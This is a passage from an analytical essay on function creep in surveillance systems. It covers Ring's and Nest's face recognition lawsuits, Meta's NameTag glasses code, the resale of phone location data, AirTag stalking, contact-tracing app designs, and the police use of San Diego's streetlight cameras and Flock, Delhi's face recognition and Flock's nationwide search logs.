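Familiar Faces does process human biometrics, but unlike Search Party, it stays off until a camera's owner turns it on. Before the launch, the Electronic Frontier Foundation sent Ring ten questions. Ring's answers, which EFF (2025) published that November, are more specific than anything in the later dispute about the email.

Ring said it processes the faces in the cloud, not on the camera, and doesn't use them to train its algorithms. The last question was whether Ring would be technically able to find every camera that had detected a particular person's face if police compelled it to, and whether Amazon had discussed this with law enforcement. Ring's whole answer was "No." This is somewhat ambiguous because the question had two parts, but the natural reading is that Ring denied both. Outsiders can compare any later product with this dated statement.

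The answer covers only what Ring could do in November 2025. The face data is already on Amazon's servers, so a search across many cameras might require new software and a policy change, but no new hardware for customers. Ring listed "database isolation" among its security measures, and this may be one obstacle to such a search. When EFF asked Ring to promise that the feature would always remain off by default, Ring replied only that customers control whether it is turned on.

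Ring seems to have made one safeguard stricter. It told EFF that it removed an unnamed person's profile if the camera didn't detect them again within the owner's video storage period, which could be 30 to 180 days. Its help page now gives 30 days. If both statements were accurate when Ring made them, the company shortened the period after launch, the opposite of the rollbacks that Naarttijärvi found in Sweden.

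Bystanders have less control than owners. Asked whether it would seek consent from anyone besides the owner, Ring pointed to an in-app message reminding customers to obey laws that may require consent. SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026) objects that a homeowner can ask a sister or a babysitter for consent, but not a courier who will come next week. A delivery driver who wanted their data deleted might have to make separate requests at hundreds or thousands of homes, according to the office of Senator Edward Markey, who had urged Amazon to abandon the feature.

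### The doorbell lawsuits

On June 1, 2026, Charles Sigwalt of Virginia sued Amazon and Ring in federal court in Washington State. The complaint, *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026), alleges that Familiar Faces collected his face data without his knowledge when he visited friends and relatives. He seeks to represent everyone in the same position. Biometric Update reported that his claims include intrusion, negligence, unjust enrichment and violations of Virginia's consumer protection and computer crime laws. They don't rest on a strict biometric privacy law like Illinois's. Ring doesn't offer the feature in Illinois, Texas or Portland, Oregon, which the complaint cites as proof that the company could respect such laws elsewhere but chooses not to.

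Similar suits against Google followed within weeks. Law360's *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection* reported that eight Virginia residents filed the first on June 29, alleging that Google's Nest cameras and doorbells scan passersby and store their faceprints. A Californian who walks past Nest cameras in her neighborhood sued two days later. The law firm Baird Holm lists another suit, *Morgan v. Google*, from July 9. One more followed on July 17.

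CNET reported on the Ring case and two of the Google cases on October 14, 2026. According to SmarterArticles, CNET wrote that the companies say the data is protected and stays on the device. For Ring, the claim that data stays on the device conflicts with what the company told EFF. On October 13, Apple announced cameras and a doorbell that can also recognize familiar faces, so the courts' rulings may soon matter to a third large company.

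Amazon and Ring have asked the court to dismiss the case. They argue that the plaintiffs haven't shown that Ring processed their own faces, and that broad state laws can't be used to create biometric claims that legislators never authorized (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*). The first argument has some force. Familiar Faces is optional, so visiting a house with a Ring doorbell doesn't prove that the camera analyzed the visitor's face. But a visitor has no good way to find out whether it did. The plaintiffs in the first Google complaint similarly say they can't tell which devices scanned them, or when, because of how Google built the system. If courts demand such proof at the outset, very few bystanders will be able to sue over features like these.

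The suits don't depend on function creep. Sigwalt objects to the stated use itself, and his complaint would be the same if Ring used faces only to tell homeowners who is at the door. The cases could still help answer the question about intent that the email left open. If either reaches discovery, when each side must hand over documents, the plaintiffs could ask for the internal plans that outsiders have not seen.

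By early November, no court had found Amazon or Google liable or allowed a suit to proceed as a class action. The Ring case is now called *Ortega v. Amazon.com*, and the plaintiffs have amended their complaint, according to their law firm, Hagens Berman. Levine (2026), in *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces*, reports that three of the Google suits have been combined into one, *In re Nest Privacy Litigation*, which has not settled. The court gave Google until December 1, 2026, to respond.

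## Face recognition in Meta's smart glasses: a memo and the app's code

Siminoff wrote his email after Search Party had launched, but an internal Meta memo from May 2025 described plans for NameTag, a face recognition feature that the company has still not released. Security researchers have also analyzed its code, so outsiders can compare the plan with what engineers built.

### Facebook's billion faceprints

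Meta has run face recognition on a huge scale before. In 2010, when the company was still called Facebook, it began suggesting which friends a user might want to tag in a photo. The stated purpose was to save people clicks, and the software suggested only friends. But almost every user is somebody's friend, so Facebook eventually had faceprints of more than a billion people.

In 2017 Facebook found new uses for them. It started telling people when someone had posted an untagged photo of them. It also added friends' names to the photo descriptions that blind users hear, years after it had introduced the original convenience feature.

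Illinois users sued under a state law requiring companies to get consent before collecting biometric data. Meta paid $650 million to settle that case and agreed in 2024 to pay Texas $1.4 billion over similar allegations, according to WIRED. In 2021, between the two settlements, Meta announced that it would shut the system down and delete the faceprints, and blind users lost the names in their photo descriptions as a result.

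Meta brought face recognition back in 2024 for two narrower uses, neither of which needs a database of ordinary people's faces. It began comparing faces in suspected scam advertisements with the profile pictures of the celebrities the ads appeared to show, and locked-out users' video selfies with the pictures on their own accounts.

The company had also tried to put face recognition into its first camera-equipped Ray-Bans in 2021, but dropped the idea because of technical challenges and ethical questions, according to Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* (2026). In 2024, two Harvard students added face recognition to Meta's glasses without the company's help. Their project ran faces captured by the glasses through face search engines such as PimEyes, then used public databases to find names, addresses, phone numbers and relatives, as *Meta reportedly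 wants to add face recognition to smart glasses* describes.

### The memo

In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was developing NameTag, a face recognition feature for its smart glasses, and might launch it that year. Pixel Envy's *Meta Plans to Add Facial Recognition to Its Smart Glasses* reproduces the report's main passages. A May 2025 memo from Reality Labs, Meta's hardware division, described plans to release the feature first to people attending a conference for the blind, and then to the general public. Meta did not release it at the conference in 2025.

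The memo also said Meta would launch during a "dynamic political environment" in which many of the groups the company expected to attack it "would have their resources focused on other concerns".

The passage about timing is hard to read charitably. Whoever wrote it expected informed critics to object and counted their distraction as an advantage. Koops's test for function creep is whether people had a chance to recognize a change and argue about it, and the memo's writer saw weaker public debate as a benefit.

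The conference plan is more ambiguous, because a company could start there either to shelter a mass-market product behind a sympathetic group of users or to test the tool with people who badly need it. The Times's quotations give the order of release but not the reason for it. They also don't mention any condition that the first release had to meet before the second. A careful trial would normally set such a condition, such as a maximum rate of wrong names.

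Still, the memo shows that by May 2025, before any blind user had tried the feature, people at Reality Labs were planning a general release. If Meta had launched NameTag at the conference purely as an accessibility tool, the stated use would have been narrower than the plan. The memo is stronger evidence of a planned first step than Siminoff's email, which named no later product, but it does not prove that Meta's leaders had approved the sequence.

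Meta had not decided whose faces the glasses should recognize. People familiar with the plans told the Times that the company was considering recognition of the wearer's connections on its platforms, and also of strangers with a public account on a site such as Instagram. Two of them said the feature would not let wearers look up just anyone. But Instagram has more than three billion monthly users, and Pixel Envy reasons that even if many have no public personal account, the glasses could identify a large proportion of the people a wearer meets.

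The memo's forecast about critics was wrong. The Electronic Privacy Information Center asked federal and state enforcers to investigate, and Democratic senators asked Meta how it would obtain consent, according to Biometric Update's *Meta urged to halt facial recognition glasses rollout, disclose law enforcement ties*. In April 2026, 75 organizations, including advocates for domestic violence survivors, told Mark Zuckerberg to halt and publicly disavow the plans in the *Coalition Letter to Meta Regarding FRT Feature* (2026), published by the ACLU of Massachusetts.

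### What the code did with a face

That April, Meta said it would take "a very thoughtful approach" before any rollout of face recognition. WIRED reported on June 4 that components of NameTag had been in the Meta AI app since January. People have downloaded that app more than 50 million times, and the glasses need it for some of their main functions.

Two outside researchers, Cooper Quintin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the pseudonymous Buchodi, reproduced key parts of WIRED's analysis. The same day, Buchodi (2026) published *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*, which describes each stage of the pipeline in the Android version in detail.

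NameTag would start with a picture from the glasses' camera. Three models on the phone then process it in the usual stages and produce a faceprint of 2,048 numbers for each face. All three follow published open-source designs, but Meta's version of the faceprint model is more than twice the size of the public one.

The app compares the new faceprint with those stored in a database on the phone, where each face can be linked to a person's name. The search index accepts only lists of exactly 2,048 numbers, the same length as the faceprints. Face models alone are weak evidence that an app identifies people, since many apps detect faces just to focus a camera. A database of names with a matching search index is much harder to explain that way.

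When the app finds a match, it shows an alert headed "Person recognized". When it doesn't, it saves the cropped picture and the faceprint in a folder called NameTagsPending, and both files remain after the phone restarts.

Buchodi tested both outcomes by feeding a 1970 portrait of the philosopher Michel Foucault to the app's own recognition code. With an empty gallery, the app saved the face and showed no alert. With one faceprint in the gallery, it announced "Recognized Michel Foucault" and saved nothing.

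Meta never switched the feature on for the public. Buchodi had to start the process by hand, saw no NameTag menus on an ordinary account, and found that the screen the alert was meant to open was missing. A researcher cited in Engadget's *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature* said that no part of the system was running or sending biometric data to Meta.

The inspection proves that Meta had built a working face recognition system and put it on customers' phones while saying it was still thinking the feature through. It doesn't prove that a launch was close, because software companies often send dormant code to everyone and turn it on only for staff or testers. Quintin told WIRED that the feature "seems nearly ready to go", but the missing screen suggests that engineers still had work to do.

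The code also doesn't show whose faces would have been in the gallery, which matters most to bystanders. WIRED found that Meta had configured the database to receive updates from the company. Buchodi traced this to a framework that syncs data between devices, but saw no faces arrive on the test account. Such a connection could copy the wearer's own contacts to a new phone or deliver faceprints that Meta had made from public Instagram photos, and the code on the phone might look the same in both cases.

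The pending folder likewise has two plausible explanations. A version of the app from May called the feature "Connections" and invited users to "remember the people you met", so a wearer might have met a new colleague at lunch and added the name that evening. Alternatively, Meta could have supplied names later, allowing the app to identify people the wearer had passed weeks before. Under either design, the phone would have kept biometric data about people who had not agreed to this, well after checking whether the wearer knew them.

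### The removal and Meta's denials

On June 5, Meta released a version of the app without the recognition software, the alert or the pending folder. WIRED found only fragments, including a label in a debugging menu and a dead link to a recognized person's profile.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation celebrated the removal, and *VICTORY* (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026) credited the public outcry. The one-day gap makes that the most likely explanation. Meta would not say why it had removed the code, whether it had planned to before WIRED's story, or whether it still intended to build the feature. Meta could also easily undo the removal by restoring the code in a later update.

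Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, wrote that the company couldn't answer questions about how NameTag would work because "the feature does not exist". Bosworth called the reporting "incredibly misleading" and "absolutely dishonest". WIRED later replied that Stone's claim depends on how one defines "feature" and "exist".

Stone had a point about the product, since no customer could use NameTag and Meta may not have decided how it would work. But Meta could have answered two of WIRED's ten questions without deciding anything about a launch: whether it had already created the database of faces, and how long the app kept pictures of people it failed to recognize. Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026) reports that Stone soon told WIRED the feature was purely exploratory, which was a more defensible description.

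### What blind people ask for

A month later, Bosworth made the accessibility case himself. In an interview that Hutchinson reports, he said the top request Meta gets from the blind community is "who's in the room with me?" He said blind users want to know which people they know are present, and that they are "not asking for a global central database of faces". He added that a veterans' group working with people who have brain injuries had a related request. Its members struggle with memory and want to know who they are talking to and their history with that person.

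To find out who is in a meeting, a blind person may have to wait for people to speak or ask them to introduce themselves.

The only evidence that it is the top request comes from Meta, though, and Bosworth gave no figures. In June the company had declined to tell WIRED whether it was building NameTag for blind or low-vision users.

Blind people's own organizations have given face recognition less prominence. In the National Federation of the Blind's *Recapping the 2026 CSUN Assistive Technology Conference* (2026), five blindness-technology specialists discussed new devices, including Meta's glasses. They wanted glasses that are loud enough for a crowded lobby and work with hearing aids, and they were delighted that Meta had opened the glasses to other companies' apps. None of them asked for glasses that name people. Four of the five had doubts even about a wristband that signals when someone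 waves or smiles, though the fifth, Everette Bacon, called it "a remarkable product". Chancey Fleet, one of the four, said she would rather have an app that let her point at a person and follow them. She also welcomed a smaller rival to Meta because it wasn't a "mega corporation" that sends footage to contractors.

The panel's silence is only weak evidence, because a podcast about a trade show isn't a survey of needs. The Federation's July convention is a slightly better guide to priorities, and none of the 16 resolutions it passed was about face recognition (National Federation of the Blind, 2026). In one, the Federation demanded that Meta stop introducing accessibility defects into Facebook and urged it to rebuild the website around accessibility by July 2027.

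Some disability advocates object to how Meta has used their cause. In *For Meta's Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought*, Aboulafia (2026), who works on disability rights at the Center for Democracy & Technology, calls accessibility a Trojan horse in this case. She quotes the American Foundation for the Blind, which called the glasses "an accessibility tool only by coincidence". She argues that the memo and the proposed range of people the glasses could recognize suggest that helping disabled people is not Meta's main reason for the feature.

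The point about range is stronger, because someone who asks which friends are in the room doesn't need the names of strangers on Instagram. The memo is less decisive. A company can want both to help blind customers and to sell a popular feature to everyone else, and a mass market may make the glasses affordable.

Disabled people are also bystanders. Aboulafia notes that many blind passers-by can't see the small light that shows the glasses are recording, and that disabled people are disproportionately likely to experience stalking and violence from partners.

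Many of the glasses' existing benefits don't depend on face recognition, so a ban on naming faces wouldn't affect them. In Meta's *Our AI Wearables Are “Changing the Game” for Disabled People* (2026), Donald Overton, an army veteran blinded by an explosion in Iraq, says the glasses help him get through airports and read the menu at dinner with his wife.

### Limiting the gallery to people the wearer knows

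Other companies already offer a narrower tool. Envision and Solos make glasses that help blind wearers recognize people they have enrolled in advance. Users of Microsoft's phone app Seeing AI similarly photograph a friend and type in a name. OpenAI faced the same request for a much more general model when it worked with the app Be My Eyes.

A gallery of this kind can answer the question as Bosworth phrased it, "What people that I know are here?" It also produces fewer false matches than a large one, which especially helps a wearer who can't check the name by looking at the face. Because the wearer has to take a picture, the friend has an obvious chance to refuse.

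It won't name anyone who hasn't been enrolled, such as a person the wearer has just met or a cousin who was overlooked. Sighted people can't tell a stranger's name from the face either, but they can read a name badge, and glasses that can read a menu should be able to do that too.

The request from people with brain injuries, "what's my history with this person", requires notes about past meetings as well as a name. Wearers or relatives could write the notes. To compile them automatically, the glasses would have to record or summarize conversations with people who may not want that. A small gallery doesn't solve this problem, because the most sensitive information would be about the wearer's friends.

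Meta could automatically enroll all of a wearer's connections on its platforms. This would help people who find enrollment difficult, but someone who accepted a friend request in 2012 did not agree to face recognition by doing so. Meta would also need faceprints for anyone who might be a wearer's connection, which is how Facebook came to hold a billion faceprints for a friends-only feature. Meta could much more easily keep to Bosworth's assurance that the aim isn't a central database if wearers enrolled people themselves and the faceprints stayed on the wearers' phones.

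Storage sets one limit on a gallery that stays on the phone. In the app that Buchodi inspected, each faceprint took up 8,192 bytes. At one faceprint per person, the totals are roughly as follows:

| People in the gallery | Storage needed |
|---|---|
| 100 enrolled friends | 0.8 megabytes |
| 1,000 online connections | 8 megabytes |
| 1 million people in a city | 8 gigabytes |
| 3 billion people | 25 terabytes |

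No phone could store a gallery of faceprints for everyone on Instagram, but many could store one for the residents of a city. Meta could also compress the faceprints, send each phone only those of people who live nearby, or do the matching on its own servers. Limited phone storage therefore wouldn't restrict the gallery to friends.

A stricter design would accept only faces that the wearer had photographed, delete everyone else's faceprints immediately, and give Meta no way to add people. The code that researchers found kept unrecognized faces and had a channel for updates from Meta. Even the stricter design would depend on Meta's restraint, because a software update could change it. Outside pressure may be a stronger safeguard, since Meta paid just over $2 billion in the Illinois and Texas settlements over its last large database of faceprints, and the laws behind those cases are still in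 force.

The Harvard project complicates the case for strict limits, because a small gallery in NameTag won't stop a determined owner from identifying strangers with Meta's glasses and a face search engine, which is already possible. But the students had to assemble their system themselves, and a built-in feature would give every owner the same ability. Sales of Meta's AI glasses rose to 7 million in 2025, from a combined 2 million in the two years before, according to Aboulafia.

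### Glasses with and without cameras

Meta has kept working on related ideas since it removed the code. *Meta Patents AI Glasses to Use Facial Recognition to Identify People* (Cox, 2026) describes a patent, published in August, for glasses that recognize people at an event and assemble video clips into a highlight reel. Companies patent many things they never sell, so the patent is poor evidence of a coming product, but it does show that Meta has considered uses for face recognition in glasses that are unrelated to disability.

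In September Meta announced Ray-Ban glasses with no camera, priced at $349, for music, calls and its AI assistant. TechSpot's *Meta's new smart glasses skip the cameras* (2026) calls the omission a clear attempt to sidestep privacy concerns, although Meta's presentation didn't draw attention to it. Leaving out the camera is a much stronger limit than any rule about galleries, since no software update can make these glasses recognize a face, but it also means they can't read a menu to a blind wearer.

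At the same time, Meta also began selling its third generation of camera glasses, which have a 12-megapixel sensor and cost $449. NameTag was still unreleased that autumn, but Meta had not ruled out releasing it.

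## What location and camera systems were later used for

Search Party and NameTag are too new to show how such systems change over time, but for some older location and camera systems, official reports, court papers and search logs cover years of use. These records often show who first asked for a new use and who agreed to it.

### Emergency calls and the trade in phone locations

911 operators can look up the address of a landline, but a driver who calls from a mobile phone after a crash may not know what road they are on. In 1996 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, ordered mobile carriers to send 911 operators each caller's location. Carriers first had to send a rough location based on the nearest cell tower, and later coordinates.

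The FCC has estimated that reaching mobile callers one minute sooner would save about 10,000 lives a year. This figure is a projection, but the benefit is hard to doubt.

Congress anticipated other uses, and in 1999 it required carriers to get a customer's "express prior authorization" before disclosing call locations for most purposes besides emergencies. Carriers later sold location data anyway to aggregators, which resold it to businesses such as roadside assistance firms. Roll Call's *Supreme Court sides with FCC power in forfeiture process* (2026) notes that the aggregators had contracts with the carriers. The carriers had therefore authorized the new use themselves, and they largely left it to the final buyers to ask phone owners for consent.

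In 2018, the New York Times reported that a former Missouri sheriff was accused of using a company best known for prison phone calls to track people's phones, including a judge's, without court orders. The next year, a reporter for the news site Motherboard paid a bounty hunter $300 to locate a phone, and the bounty hunter found it.

How much of this the emergency rule caused is debatable. To connect a call, a carrier has to know which tower the phone is using, so carriers could have sold tower locations even without a rule about 911. But Motherboard also reported that some bounty hunters had obtained much more precise satellite-assisted positions, which are more closely linked to the original purpose because carriers were supposed to use them for emergencies.

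News reports of security breaches led the FCC to investigate, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Federal Communications Commission v. AT&T Inc*, and in 2024 it fined the four largest carriers a total of nearly $200 million. The fines were $80 million for T-Mobile, $57 million for AT&T, nearly $47 million for Verizon and $12 million for Sprint, according to Capacity's *Supreme Court backs FCC*. AT&T and Verizon paid, then argued that the FCC had denied them a jury trial. In June 2026, eight years after the first reports, the Supreme Court ruled against them, 8 to 1. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Says Quick Jury Trial Not Needed on FCC Fines* (2026) explains that the justices treated the FCC's orders as statements of its views, and that carriers need not pay the fines right away. The ruling settled how the FCC may issue a fine, but did not decide whether the carriers had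 broken the law.

### AirTags and the people they follow

Apple began selling the AirTag, a $29 tracker the size of a large coin, in April 2021. It sends out a Bluetooth signal instead of using a satellite receiver. Any iPhone that passes nearby reports its own position to Apple, encrypted so that only the tag's owner can read it. Apple said the tag was for finding keys and bags.

Stalkers could use AirTags without modifying them or getting anyone's permission. Motherboard asked dozens of large US police departments for all reports mentioning AirTags from an eight-month period, and eight departments supplied 150 reports. In 50 of them, a woman had called the police because her phone alerted her that someone else's AirTag was moving with her. Half of those women suspected a particular man, such as a former partner.

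Such records can't show how common stalking with AirTags is. Most of the departments didn't supply records, and a woman whose phone gave no warning had no reason to call. People with Android phones were especially likely to go uncounted because they didn't get automatic warnings until 2023. The app Apple gave them in December 2021 searched for tags only when the user told it to.

Apple tightened the AirTag's safeguards after launch. At first, an AirTag that had been away from its owner for three days would make a noise the next time somebody moved it. Apple soon cut the wait to between 8 and 24 hours. In March 2024, a federal judge in California let three people who said stalkers had used AirTags against them proceed with claims that the design was negligent or defective. In May 2024, Apple and Google introduced a common standard so that either company's phones could detect trackers from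 different makers.

The warnings also alert a thief who steals a bicycle with an AirTag under the saddle, which makes the tag less useful for its stated purpose. The tag's privacy protections also conflict with each other. A tag changes the identifier it broadcasts so that strangers can't use it to track its owner, but a phone can recognize a tag that is moving with someone only if the identifier stays the same for a while. Apple therefore made tags change their identifiers much less often when they are away from their owners.

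Customers used the same capability for another purpose. Apple didn't change what the system was for, so this isn't function creep in Koops's sense. The company then had to decide how much convenience to give up to protect bystanders. Airlines have been able to use AirTag locations to trace lost luggage since late 2024, so the sympathetic use has grown too.

### Contact tracing with and without a central record

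Singapore launched its contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, in March 2020. Phones running it exchanged regularly changing pseudonyms over Bluetooth. When a user tested positive for COVID-19, health officials asked for all the pseudonyms the user's phone had received. Hoepman (2021) explains in *A Critique of the Google Apple Exposure Notification (GAEN) Framework* that the authorities' central server could turn these pseudonyms back into phone numbers and identities.

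The government said it would use the data only for contact tracing. In January 2021 a minister told parliament that the police could also obtain it for criminal investigations, under a general evidence law that predated the app. Officials then disclosed that the police had already done so once, in a murder case. By then nearly 80 percent of residents had the app or an equivalent token, and the government was starting to require one or the other for entry to many public places.

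After an outcry, parliament passed a law in February 2021 that limited police use to seven kinds of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping, and made misuse of the data a crime. The law narrowed the powers the police had in January, but it also made a permanent exception to the original promise. The government shut the system down in early 2023 and said it had deleted the data, apart from the records in the murder case.

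Singapore's government credited its digital tools with cutting the time needed to trace a patient's contacts from four days to less than a day and a half. The claim is plausible, but it comes from the system's owner, and the government's human tracers were also gaining experience during that period.

Apple and Google released a different design in 2020, based on the same kind of Bluetooth exchange. Each day a phone picks a random key, K. For each interval i of 10 to 20 minutes, it computes an identifier

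I = f(K, i)

where f is a public function, and broadcasts it. Phones nearby store the identifiers they receive for 14 days. Anyone who has the key can recompute that day's identifiers, but without the key they look like unrelated random numbers.

A TraceTogether user who tested positive uploaded the identifiers their phone had received from nearby phones, which amounted to a list of the people they had met. A user of the Google–Apple system uploads only the keys that generated the identifiers their own phone sent. Other phones download these keys, recompute the identifiers, and warn their owners if any match those they have stored. The health authority's server holds random keys from infected people but no record of who met whom, so the police can't obtain one from it.

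Hoepman, a Dutch computer scientist, argues that the design is less safe than it looks. Apple and Google put the matching software into the operating system, where users can turn it off but can't easily remove it. He calls this a "dormant functionality for mass surveillance". The system asks for consent before an app uploads a user's keys, but not before the app checks for matches. A health app could therefore report every match to a central server without the user noticing. A government could also install Bluetooth beacons at an abortion clinic or a journalist's office, label them as infected, and learn from a compromised app which phones had been near them. Apple and Google limited ordinary apps to about six checks a day, but Google allowed a million for approved test accounts. Hoepman concludes that the remaining protection depends on the two companies refusing to approve such apps.

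He is right that the Google–Apple design doesn't make tracking impossible, but it keeps most of the obstacles that a central record removes. His examples of its misuse are explicitly hypothetical, and his actual cases of function creep, in Singapore and Australia, come from centralized apps. A police officer who wanted to repurpose TraceTogether had to ask for data that the government already held. Someone repurposing the Google–Apple system would have to write a deceptive app, get it past two foreign companies and persuade people to install it, and could then look back only two weeks.

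It also gave health officials less information. Hoepman notes that they couldn't learn how an infection had spread, and that people who received a warning couldn't find out what kind of contact they'd had, which might have helped them decide what to do. Low uptake was another weakness of voluntary apps. *The Fallibility of Contact-Tracing Apps* (Sapiezynski, Pruessing and Sekara, 2020) cites epidemiologists' estimate that digital tracing would have to find and isolate at least 60 percent of contacts within a few days, and reports disappointing adoption of the early opt-in apps. Singapore got much higher uptake by making participation hard to avoid.

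### San Diego's streetlights

In December 2016 San Diego's city council unanimously approved a contract with GE Current to fit about 8,600 streetlights with energy-saving bulbs and about 4,200 with sensors. According to The Next Web (2020), the city would pay off the total cost of about $30 million, a third of it for the sensors, over thirteen years with savings on its energy bills. The sensors, which included cameras, would collect data on traffic and parking.

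According to the San Diego City Attorney's Office's *Report on Intelligent Cities Street Lights* (2020), the police met with other city departments about a year and a half after the vote to discuss using the lights to solve crimes. In August 2018 they made their first request, for footage of a downtown homicide. Nobody asked the council to vote on this new use. The police procedure attached to the report dates from March 2019, seven months after that request.

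There is little sign of a hidden plan. According to the City Attorney's Office, the sustainability department chose the locations solely for their value in planning, and the police were not involved. The San Diego Union-Tribune's history of the dispute, republished as PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), also says that the police took well over a year to realize the lights had cameras. PANA, an immigrant and refugee group, campaigned against the cameras, so it had no reason to favor an account that clears the police.

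The ordinance mentioned "public safety" alongside traffic and parking, and a schedule of services in the contract described access to photos and video. *San Diego, Street Smarts and Surveillance* (Goodman and Paul, 2020) calls this data-gathering "in plain sight". But most residents learned about the cameras only from news reports in 2019, according to In These Times' *How San Diego Built a Surveillance Apparatus Under the Guise of “Sustainability”*. This fits Koops's definition well, because the documents allowed for the change but nobody presented it to the public as a change until it had happened.

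By January 2020 the police had asked for footage in more than 200 investigations and said it had helped solve more than 100 crimes. The City Attorney's Office broke down the first 246 cases:

| Type of case | Number |
|---|---|
| Fatal collisions, serious-injury collisions and felony hit-and-runs | 79 |
| Homicide or attempted homicide | 44 |
| Robbery or burglary | 36 |
| Felony assault with a weapon | 33 |
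| Sexual assault | 13 |
| Vandalism | 11 |
| All others, including one of illegal dumping | 30 |

The police did the counting, and nobody tested how many of the crimes detectives would have solved without the footage. Some individual cases are hard to dismiss, though. One driver ran a red light, killed a woman in another car and blamed her husband, who was driving that car. Footage cleared the husband. Footage also helped to convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot a fleeing man.

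Voice of San Diego reported that police also used the cameras at least 35 times during Black Lives Matter protests in the summer of 2020, to look for evidence against protesters accused of vandalism, assault and other crimes. This use was more divisive, but a rule limiting the cameras to solving crimes wouldn't have prevented it, because police could have described each case as an ordinary criminal investigation.

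On June 30, 2020, the sensors on San Diego's streetlights stopped producing traffic and parking data because the city didn't want to pay for the service while it negotiated a new contract. Ubicquia, which had bought the technology, offered to keep video available to the police at no cost, and the mayor accepted. For more than two months, only the police had use of the sensors. In Volokh's cost-lowering slope, a second use usually shares equipment paid for through the first, but here police use continued after the city had stopped paying for traffic and parking data.

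That September Mayor Kevin Faulconer had the sensors on all 3,200 smart streetlights turned off (Wray, 2020, *San Diego switches off streetlight sensors pending regulation*). He blamed the council, which wouldn't approve funds until it had passed a law on surveillance technology (Smart Cities Dive, 2020).

The law the council passed in 2022 required public disclosure, review by a privacy board and a council vote for surveillance technology. In August 2023 the council used this process to let police put cameras and license-plate readers on 500 streetlights, as Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* (2023) reported. The new network was smaller but more capable, since the earlier cameras couldn't read plates. This time the city said openly that the cameras were for the police, and opponents could argue against them before the vote.

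### How San Diego counted the benefits

The plate readers came from Flock Safety, whose planned link with Ring never launched. Inside San Diego's *City Council to Hold Annual Review of Highly Effective License Plate Reader Technology* reports that San Diego's mayor credited them with more than 420 arrests, 600 investigations and 440 recovered vehicles by late 2025. The mayor also said that they had helped with a third of the city's homicide investigations in 2024, and that four of those could not have been solved without them. The City of San Diego's *Automatic License Plate Reader (ALPR)* (2025), a police presentation, lists people the readers helped find, including a missing man with dementia and a suspect in the attempted kidnapping of a six-year-old.

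These benefits are real, but the totals are hard to interpret because "assisted" can mean that a reader supplied the decisive clue or that it confirmed what a detective already knew. The mayor also pointed out that vehicle theft fell 20 percent in 2024. It fell about 17 percent nationwide that year, according to the National Insurance Crime Bureau, so most of the drop probably had other causes.

In comments on the City of San Diego's *Revised Annual Report* (2025), the city's privacy board asked the police to explain 140,000 queries in light of the number of arrests and recovered vehicles. Many searches will find nothing, but a count of successes alone doesn't show how many people's movements the police looked up.

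The City of San Diego (2025) disclosed that other California police agencies had been able to search its plate data for a short time after launch, which the police had "mistakenly left out" of their first annual report. In July 2025 the department ordered staff to enter a case number or another unique code for each search instead of a vague phrase, according to the San Diego Police Department's *Annual Surveillance Report* (2025). That made later searches easier to check.

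The council renewed the program in December 2025. Axios' *San Diego approves continued license plate reader use* (2025) reports that the department acknowledged it had by then shared data with federal agencies, though not for immigration enforcement. A majority of the council supported the contract again in June 2026.

In November, McWhinney (2026) revealed in *San Diego Police Used Flock to Surveil Officers, Domestic Violence Victim* that police officials had used Flock in an internal investigation. They suspected an officer of having a sexual relationship with a domestic violence victim, one of the people the system was supposed to protect, and tracked the movements of both.

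Four days later the council voted 7 to 0 to end the use of Flock. Raul Campillo, a former supporter, had changed his position over the internal investigation. Stephen Whitburn, another former supporter, had changed his in October because immigrants feared that the cameras were helping federal agents, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a republished local news report. The council also voted 5 to 2 to withdraw its authorization for the streetlight cameras, according to KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026). The city cut off officers' access within a day and began arranging for Flock to erase the data that police had not saved as evidence.

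San Diego has shut down two camera networks. This supports the view Volokh attributes to van der Burg, that a society able to stop now will be able to stop later. But police used the first network for two years before the city stopped it, and the second for nearly three.

### Delhi's search for missing children

The Delhi police acquired face recognition in 2018, and later cited a High Court case about missing children as their authority for it. In an April 2018 test, they compared photographs of missing children with those of about 45,000 children in care homes. The government told the court that the software had recognized 2,930 children in four days, and newspapers around the world repeated the figure.

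The figure is the number of matches, not the number of children who went home. The police later told the court, in August 2018, that the system was 2 percent accurate. The following year, India's ministry for women and children told the court that accuracy was below 1 percent and that the software had failed to tell boys from girls. Children's faces change quickly, so matching them is unusually hard, but the contrast shows how unreliable early success figures from a system's promoters can be.

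In December 2019 the Indian Express reported that police had used the software to screen the crowd at a rally for Prime Minister Narendra Modi. They had taken faces from footage of earlier protests and looked for people they thought might cause a disturbance. The police appear to have decided to do this themselves, without a new law or court order. They used the same software with different photographs in the gallery.

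Use widened further after deadly riots in Delhi in February 2020. Home Minister Amit Shah told parliament that face recognition had identified more than 1,100 people, with the help of photographs from voter cards and driving licenses. Anyone with a voter card could now be in the gallery. Identifying people who took part in deadly violence is a serious public purpose that many people would support. But the total doesn't show how many of those people the software had confused with someone else, and the results in the missing-children case were a strong reason to check.

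The first known use of the system on a crowd came less than two years after the trial with children's photographs, even though the system had performed poorly at its original task. Public records don't show whether the police were already considering this use when they bought the system.

### Flock's search logs

Flock's license plate readers photograph every passing car and record its plate, color, make and model, along with the time and place. Police present them mainly as a way to find stolen cars, missing people and suspects. Because agencies can share data, an officer in one town can often search thousands of networks across the country, according to EFF.

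Flock prompts the officer to enter a reason or case number for each search. EFF used public records requests to obtain logs of more than 12 million searches by more than 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. Hundreds of the searches concerned political protests, including the "No Kings" demonstrations against the Trump administration. The Record's *Flock Safety cameras used to monitor protesters, rights group finds* reports that more than 50 agencies, some of them federal, ran these protest-related searches.

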